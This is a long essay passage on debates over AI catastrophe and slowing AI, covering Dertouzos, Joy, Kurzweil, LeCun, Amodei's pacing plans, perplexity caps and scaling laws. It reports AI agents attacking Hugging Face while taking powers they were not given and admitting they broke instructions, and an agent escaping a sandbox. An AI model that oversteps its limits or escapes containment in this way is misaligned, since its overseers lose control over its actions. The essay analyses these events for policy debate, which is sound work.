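This argument adds a mechanism to Dertouzos's point about usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw his line between the imagined and the likely more precisely. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle it. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made today could show whether it will happen. Catastrophic misalignment means that an advanced AI causes a disaster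 by acting against its developers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as speculative because studying it may show that the danger never existed.

Comparing AI to an asteroid makes waiting for evidence look safer than it is. Building more capable AI to see whether it is dangerous might create the danger, whereas measuring an asteroid doesn't bring it closer.

Their argument about probabilities is harder to dismiss. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the rules. For AI catastrophe there is no record or precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a fair criticism of the 30 per cent risk of extinction that Joy borrowed from Leslie, and it would apply equally to a claim that the risk was one in a million.

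Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research and requiring companies to disclose more, so they avoid Dertouzos's mistake of treating ignorance as a reason to relax. They also want governments to choose policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for software. They call the general approach *resilience*, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

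In May 2026 they published another essay on the subject with the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They conceded that the argument that AI will be slow to replace workers does not apply to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. For misuse they rely on defenders having good tools too. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems.

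They don't rule out acting early, but they think a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens people who would not be responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Sanders and Casar's bill does the first two, though it goes through normal lawmaking.

The weakest part of the plan is that it depends on governments to carry it out. Resilience takes money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the U.S. government has been poor at all of this. They list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are badly defended now. If governments don't prepare, following the plan will in practice mean only waiting.

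The 2025 essay also argued that organisations would not trust AI with important decisions until it had proved reliable in smaller ones, so a system that took its goals too literally would fail early and do little damage. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this, since it began in a safety exercise. But Hugging Face had not entrusted the agents with anything. They took powers for themselves, and the argument depends on AI systems having only the powers that people give them.

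### Their trigger is recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of "ready to stop" is the advice in their 2025 essay that policymakers improve their "readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". Narayanan (2026) described such a change in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He said that the normal technology framework is right "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, and added that he wasn't losing sleep over the possibility.

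He explained why in a note that September, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research AI was doing. Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that even automating the whole process need not speed up progress. Many software companies already had AI write nearly all their code, but they still needed engineers and were shipping software only moderately faster. He expected people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task. He welcomed the resulting slowdown because it gives people chances to notice when something is wrong. Control could fail in a closed loop with no people in it, and he thought such a loop was a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing a company uses. On this point he is quite close to the campaigners he usually disagrees with.

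Waiting for evidence also requires someone to look for it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will test, among other things, whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial regularly with better models, as an early warning.

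Dertouzos had no such test, and adding one makes his rule far more usable. The warning could still come late. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and his colleagues agree that progress on tasks with checkable answers has been rapid. If AI can speed up research that much while people still do the open-ended part, a lot could change before an agent writes an acceptable paper by itself. Changing course is also vaguer than stopping, and Kapoor and his colleagues don't say what governments should do if the agents pass.

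### LeCun's answer to the slowdown calls

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the improvement of the most capable models. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued that the industry should slow down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used that time to make the models safe.

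Yann LeCun opposes all of this. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. He used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents with rogue agents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what their developers asked, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

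LeCun is probably right that better engineering would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. His claim that the agents did exactly what people asked is less convincing, since Axios reported that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking instructions. He also told Forlini that many AI laboratories don't understand the fundamentals of cybersecurity. If he is right, it isn't very reassuring that better engineering could prevent such attacks, because those laboratories may not know how to do it.

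Yann LeCun's larger argument is that today's AI isn't intelligent enough to be a threat. In April he said language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). According to Park's Korean article *Yann LeCun: 'AI ruling humanity is science fiction'* (2026), he told a meeting in Seoul in October that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over. He added that, except in mathematics and software development, today's systems merely replay knowledge people have already accumulated.

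That is a very large exception. Breaking into another company's computers is a software task, and so is much of the work of building better AI. These systems wouldn't need to understand the physical world to speed up AI research or copy files between computers, though LeCun may be right that they understand little about it. His point about gradual progress is stronger, because gradual change gives people time to respond, but it holds only if AI research doesn't speed up too much.

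### Which of Dertouzos's premises survive

Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun do not share Dertouzos's doubts about hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on history constantly. One of their examples is encryption, which the U.S. government tried to restrict because criminals might use it. The government eventually gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, which they clearly think was a good outcome. LeCun's favourite example is the jet engine. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet, how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers later made it extremely reliable, partly by learning from failures, but a failed jet engine can do only limited damage. The comparison assumes that AI's early failures will be similarly limited, which Joy denied.

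They also now disagree about whether machines are intelligent. LeCun still accepts Dertouzos's premise, except in mathematics and software, but he no longer shares the view that nobody can see a way forward, since he is trying to build a new kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have dropped the premise. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and Narayanan told his audience in Seoul, "We're not AI skeptics." Their case now rests on Dertouzos's 2001 argument that people are slow to change, which they no longer apply to attackers.

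All three distinguish imagined dangers from likely ones. LeCun also shares Dertouzos's irritation with people who present frightening ideas to the public as inevitable, and calls the warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman "incredibly destructive". According to TechSpot, he gave his own rule for when to stop in 2023: "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

The other critics of the calls for a slowdown do not appeal to faith, and Karpf (2026) shows why relying on it would be unwise. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI's harms worse, but he objects to letting the AI industry restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had offered to let METR monitor his company and compared this to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank regulators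 are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

This objection doesn't require any doubt about what AI can do, and it also applies to trigger rules. Amodei has such a rule too. In a second essay on November 30, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but said that "we would stop" if they ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Dertouzos left that judgement to everyone's full humanity, whereas Amodei leaves it, at least in part, to people whose company would lose a lot of money by stopping.

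## The case for limits short of a halt

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the danger was real and with Dertouzos that research should go on. At public debates he often ended up defending Joy against speakers who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), his answer to Joy, he wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought Joy wanted to give up far too much.

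### Banning designs instead of fields

Kurzweil thought nobody could give up nanotechnology, because it isn't a single project that a government could cancel. Engineers in many industries keep making things smaller, each for their own reasons, and they will reach the scale of molecules if they carry on. A company or country that dropped out would commit "economic suicide". If governments did ban the field, people would continue the work underground, without ethics or regulation, and terrorists might end up with all the expertise.

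The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile. If nanotechnology advances because thousands of engineers work on it openly, a few people working in secret should make much slower progress. Kurzweil's warning is more convincing for pathogens, which a single laboratory might be able to make.

To show how hard it is to separate good technology from bad, Kurzweil quoted a passage arguing that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest. He then revealed that Kaczynski had written it, a trick that had startled Joy when Kurzweil used it in his book. The passage is awkward for Joy, but also for Kurzweil, whose fine-grained relinquishment means dropping the bad parts. He could answer that we can give up dangerous products even if we can't separate the knowledge behind them from useful knowledge. Chemists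 can study molecules without ever building a machine that copies itself in the wild. But that knowledge would then be available to anyone willing to break a rule against building one, which is what Joy feared.

### The broadcast architecture

Kurzweil gave two examples of designs he would ban. The first is any physical machine that can replicate in a natural environment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to develop such machines. The second is any replicating machine that contains its own instructions for replication.

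A bacterium carries the instructions for making another bacterium in its DNA, so each copy can go on copying without outside help. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle designed an alternative called the *broadcast architecture*, in which each machine has the equipment to build a copy but has to fetch the instructions from a secure central server. If the operators shut the server down, copying stops everywhere.

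Suppose a machine needs instructions from a server to copy itself, and the population doubles every day. After ten days there are about a thousand machines. If the operators notice a problem and shut down the server then, there will still be about a thousand on day thirty, whereas machines that carried their own instructions would have passed a billion. Drexler had the similar idea of designing machines that quickly stop working unless someone supplies an essential ingredient that is rare in nature.

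These protections work well against accidents but do little against someone who wants the machines to spread, since that person would build the instructions in. The server would also have to be very secure, because a thief would need to steal the instructions only once. Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms already carry their own code. He hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace DNA inside living things, but that would come too late to help against the engineered diseases he expected much sooner.

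AI has a rough parallel. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can switch the model off for everyone, but it loses that power when it publishes the weights.

### Whether defences can keep up

Kurzweil didn't expect bans to be enough. He also wanted regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by the police and "immune" responses designed for each technology. Joy had objected that Drexler's immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. Kurzweil's proposal of a separate defence for each threat was more modest, and a defence aimed at one virus is much less likely to attack everything else.

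Kurzweil's evidence was the computer virus. People developed defences that mostly worked, despite early fears that more sophisticated viruses would destroy the networks they infected. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, but thought it strengthened his case, because people release non-lethal viruses more freely and defend against them less seriously. He argued that the response to something lethal would be "vastly more intense".

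Kurzweil may be right that the response would be intense, but Joy was worried about time, and an intense response can still come too late. People got good at stopping computer viruses by surviving many of them and fixing the weaknesses each one exposed. If the first engineered plague spread widely before anyone recognised it, nobody would get the same chance to practise.

### Max More's case for going faster

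Max More was a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, a think tank that wanted people to overcome ageing and other human limits. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling".

Max More doubted that six billion people would ever agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He thought a partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since only responsible people would disarm. He recognized that reckless developers would also ignore Kurzweil's narrower bans. He supported those bans for whoever would accept them, but concluded that open societies should speed up their research to defend themselves against those who would not.

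Speeding up research helps only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. But More doesn't explain why hostile groups would not learn from the same research. He also sets genetic engineering aside as an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, so he skips the technology that a small group could most easily use to do great harm.

More's ethical argument is better. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might otherwise lose eternal life. More thought Joy had similarly understated what people would lose through relinquishment. Billions of people were ill or hungry, and everyone was going to die. More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people ignored because it happened one person at a time.

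More than fifty million people died each year around 2000, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved roughly sixty million lives in expectation. So if research was going to cure all disease and ageing, and a halt delayed the cure by a year, nearly as many people would die because of the delay as the one-point reduction would save. This is a serious objection to a long halt with small benefits, but a weak one if the danger is anywhere near the 30 per cent that Leslie estimated. A halt that removed the whole of that risk could last about thirty years before it did more harm than good. The calculation is also generous to More's side, since it assumes that the cure will come and leaves out everyone born later.

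More also wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". A person can reasonably take that view about their own life, but extinction would also kill everyone who disagreed.

### What tunnel vision leaves out

Joy, Kurzweil and More all wrote as though technology would go wherever engineers could take it unless someone deliberately held it back. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought this left out most of what happens to a technology. Joy had complained that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they replied that he overlooked the brakes because he considered only the technology itself.

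They used the term *tunnel vision* for the mistake of projecting a new technology forward while forgetting that courts, regulators, customers and protesters will interfere. Enthusiasts and pessimists both make this mistake, which is why *Wired* could switch so quickly from promoting technology to publishing Joy's warning.

Brown and Duguid's best example is genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s the industry looked unstoppable, both to those who thought it would end hunger and to those who thought it would ruin the environment. Then European campaigners put legal and political obstacles in its way, and protesters in India attacked companies that sold engineered seeds. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. The grain company Archer Daniels Midland turned away carloads of grain that it feared contained StarLink, an engineered maize. Aventis, which owned StarLink, had earned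 less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. One disappointed supporter told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead.

Protests against genetically modified crops slowed the industry and changed what it sold, but they didn't stop it. Farmers now plant these crops on several times as much land as they did in 2000. Brown and Duguid needed only to show that people can redirect a technology, so the example still supports their argument.

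However, consumer pressure works because companies need something from the public. Monsanto had to sell seeds to farmers, who had to sell food to shoppers. A person making a plague in a private laboratory has no customers. Consumer pressure is also weak against an AI company that uses a new model only internally, to build the next one.

Brown and Duguid described checks on research inside laboratories. Researchers compete and collaborate, so they are "looking over each other's shoulders all the time", and the same contacts help spread countermeasures when something goes wrong. American government bodies such as the National Institutes of Health already monitored many laboratories doing risky work. Brown and Duguid also thought replicating machines would depend on surroundings that people could control. Joy hoped individual scientists would refuse dangerous work, but Brown and Duguid thought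 this was too weak a response to the threat he described, and that new technologies might require new institutions.

Kurzweil was willing to accept more surveillance, though he knew it would be contentious. Brown and Duguid warned that people who exaggerate a threat may overreact and come to treat civil liberties as "an expendable luxury".

### From banned designs to slower progress

Fine-grained relinquishment is difficult to apply to today's AI because developers discover many of a general model's abilities after training it, whereas an engineer can leave self-replication out of a machine's design. The AI companies and their employees who wanted limits in 2026 therefore mostly proposed to control how quickly or how far models improve.

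In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, called for an option to slow or pause AI development. In July *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees, called for tools that would make slowing down possible. Neither was calling for a slowdown yet.

In September, Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

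Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the other companies.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
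3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei did not support the calls for a pause in 2023 because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to prevent those problems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now considers models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong. Amodei wants to slow down so that researchers can learn more before the next model arrives, whereas Joy wanted people to protect themselves by not learning certain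 things. This makes pacing much easier to defend to scientists, but its benefit depends on how well companies use the time.

In November, Amodei followed his earlier plan with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, test and audit them, and admit outside evaluators. It would also slow down the most advanced models and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still opposed a pause because he thought it would let authoritarian states build AI first and because he believed developers could make AI safe.

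### OpenAI's successive limits

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal's two principles are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable themselves, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

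They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Better training would not remove that danger, so the danger is a reason to cap AI's capabilities as well as to slow its development.

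Like the Statement on Superintelligence, OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But Altman and Brockman didn't give the number that a threshold needs. Constantin points out that they also didn't say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to those that didn't. In a brief commentary under the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

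That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did stop once without a rule requiring it to. The company says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. It wants shared rules so that companies don't fall behind for being cautious.

### Measuring a limit with perplexity

OpenAI did suggest a yardstick eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score means better prediction.

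A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, researchers show the model text it was not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. If it gives 1/2 to one token and 1/8 to the next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

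Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call log-perplexity or *loss*. They usually measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to cross a limit on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might get there, for example, by replacing today's method of reading a model's written reasoning with a new one. Log-perplexity is an appealing measure because it has tracked general ability for years. Better prediction also allows better compression, because a program can store text in less space if it can guess most of what comes next, and Pachocki thinks progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim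 (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test (a perplexity of about 2), and says he doesn't know what they will be.

Recent figures give some reason to hurry. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity itself was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

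### What perplexity misses

The same figures also show a flaw in the measure. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, almost entirely because of what the company did after pretraining, especially *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

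He called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's proposal and called loss "an excellent research tool", but gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit.

A limit on loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

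The measure is also easy to game, since a developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a developer could surely build. It would predict ordinary text badly without being any safer.

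Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to behave badly. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make the next models more dangerous than equally capable models trained without it.

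According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements are closer to what people fear but harder to reduce to a single number.

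Even a crude limit, such as a cap on perplexity, might do some good. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. If a dangerous ability were two years away, halving the speed would give developers two more years to prepare, about as much time as Amodei hoped to gain. But the developers of the models Ivanov studied weren't under a cap, and Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for companies that were. Those companies would have a strong reason to put more money into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller. Larsen and colleagues similarly conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but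 less good than other ways of pacing.

### Companies setting their own limits

Dave Karpf objects to these proposals because of who is making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise the plan when it becomes inconvenient.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says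 that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Amodei's November outline partly addresses this criticism. A law could require companies to admit evaluators and punish companies that obstructed the evaluators' work. It's also hard to see how a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would benefit Anthropic, which already uses AI for much of its research. But Karpf's deeper complaint still applies, because a company would have drafted the rules the government enforced. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission use their existing powers and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

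The argument over perplexity shows how company interests can affect even a technical choice. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, which is a perplexity of 4. Another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity per token is only 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would make them look closer to the threshold than they are. Measuring perplexity per character would fix most of this. But each company's model would still do better on text that resembled its own training data, so someone would have to choose the test, and if the companies chose it themselves, they would be deciding which of their competitors had to stop first.

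## Whether faster chips make smarter machines

Anyone who wants to slow AI down needs to know what makes it improve. Joy thought faster chips would improve AI, but Dertouzos thought this was a mistake in reasoning.

### The program Joy left out

Joy expected chip performance to double twenty times between 2000 and 2030, an increase of about a millionfold. He thought this would provide roughly human-level computing power, and concluded that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030.

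The forecast rests entirely on hardware, since no advance in software had persuaded Joy that intelligent machines were close. He had long believed that the big advances in information technology came from physical scientists, not computer scientists, and news about single-molecule circuits led him to extend the trend to 2030.

He left out the program. A word processor from 2000 would start up sooner on a computer a million times as fast, but it would still be a word processor. Dertouzos made this point in MIT Technology Review with his remark about moving your arms faster. Jim Davies, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was more exact. In *Letters to the Editor* (Davies, 2000), printed in *Wired* that July, he wrote that much of the most advanced AI research did not even tax the computers of the day. He thought the bottleneck was people's understanding of intelligence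 "at a process level". If he was right, a faster chip would have been little use to researchers, because they had nothing to run on it.

Kurzweil (2001) proposed a more general theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019. But chips were only the fifth technology in the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, so he expected a sixth to continue it. He attributed the pattern to feedback, since engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful.

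His chart measures speed per dollar, so it can't show that machines were getting smarter. Kurzweil also claimed that the pace of technological progress as a whole was doubling every decade, which would fit 20,000 years of progress into the twenty-first century. Nobody has a unit for progress of that kind. (He seems to have reached 20,000 by crediting each decade with the pace it reaches only at its end. A smooth doubling gives about 15,000.)

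### Three claims about speed

People who link computing power to intelligence could mean any of these:

- Speed is sufficient. With enough computing power a machine will be intelligent, whatever program it runs.
- Speed is necessary. Nobody can make an intelligent machine without a great deal of computing power.
- Speed helps people find methods. On fast machines, researchers can discover programs that they could not have discovered, or recognised as good, on slow ones.

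Dertouzos refuted the claim that speed alone makes machines smarter, but nobody in the dispute would have defended it in those words. Chess is a partial exception to his argument. A chess program that looks ahead plays better when it has time to examine more moves, so a faster chip improves its play without any change to the program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on speed, but it could only play chess, however fast it ran.

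Davies's letter is evidence against necessity, at least for the methods researchers used in 2000. It is not evidence against the idea that speed helps people find better methods. Joy's case depended on that idea, but he never argued for it.

### How training uses computing power

If a programmer writes every rule of a program, a faster chip only runs the rules faster. In training, however, the computer's running time goes into producing the program.

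A language model starts with random weights. The training software shows it some text and checks what probability it gave to each token that came next. For every weight, the software works out whether a slight increase would have raised or lowered those probabilities, then nudges the weight in the direction that raises them. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running a trained model faster doesn't make it smarter, but more computing power during training lets a developer use more weights or more text, which produces a different and usually better program.

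Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most effective AI methods in the long run are search and learning, because they keep improving as computing power grows. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who tried to build human knowledge into their programs eventually lost to those who used these general methods. Sutton advised researchers to work on the kinds of programs that can use more computing power, since most can't, but he did not claim that computing power alone is enough.

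This is also an uncomfortable answer to Davies, because researchers got past the bottleneck without understanding intelligence. They found a procedure that produces capable programs, and they still can't explain most of what a model does by looking at its weights.

### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that the payoff from training was predictable. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts, they found that a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size grow, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. This is their *scaling law*:

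L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss that the formula predicts for a fully trained model.
- N is the number of weights in the model, which researchers also call parameters.
- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a are constants that describe how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows.
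- B and b do the same for having too little training text.

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software calculates how to change the weights.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors when it should have added them up. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The team had also reported margins of error so narrow that it would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify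 them. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

Hoffmann's team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per weight. The table compares Chinchilla with a model that has ten times as many weights and is trained on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the compute.

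| | Chinchilla | Ten times the weights and text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Floor, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^a | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^b | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |
| Predicted loss with the 2022 constants | 1.9208 | 1.8062 |

A hundredfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by about 0.088, nearly a quarter less than the 0.115 predicted with the uncorrected constants. The correction also changes how a developer should divide compute between model size and training text. The old constants implied about 70 tokens of text per weight, whereas the new ones imply about 20, which matches both the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla and the results of the team's two other methods of analysis.

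Training compute has steeply diminishing returns. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute. At Joy's rate of one doubling every eighteen months, faster chips alone would take more than eight years to provide that increase.

The formula is only a fit to data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's main results hold under three different ways of counting Chinchilla's weights. But *Skaling* (2026) fitted it and a newer formula to a restricted set of training runs, then used both to predict runs far outside that set. The older formula's errors were about six times as large as the newer one's.

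### From lower loss to more ability

A fall of 0.088 in average loss, which takes Chinchilla's perplexity from about 7.2 to 6.6, can conceal a large change in a few tokens. If one token in fifty is the answer to a problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, the average loss falls by ln(90)/50, or about 0.09, if nothing else changes. A model could therefore go from almost always failing at problems to usually solving them while its loss barely changed. Its loss could also fall by 0.09 because it got slightly better at predicting commas. The scaling law can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to test for abilities separately.

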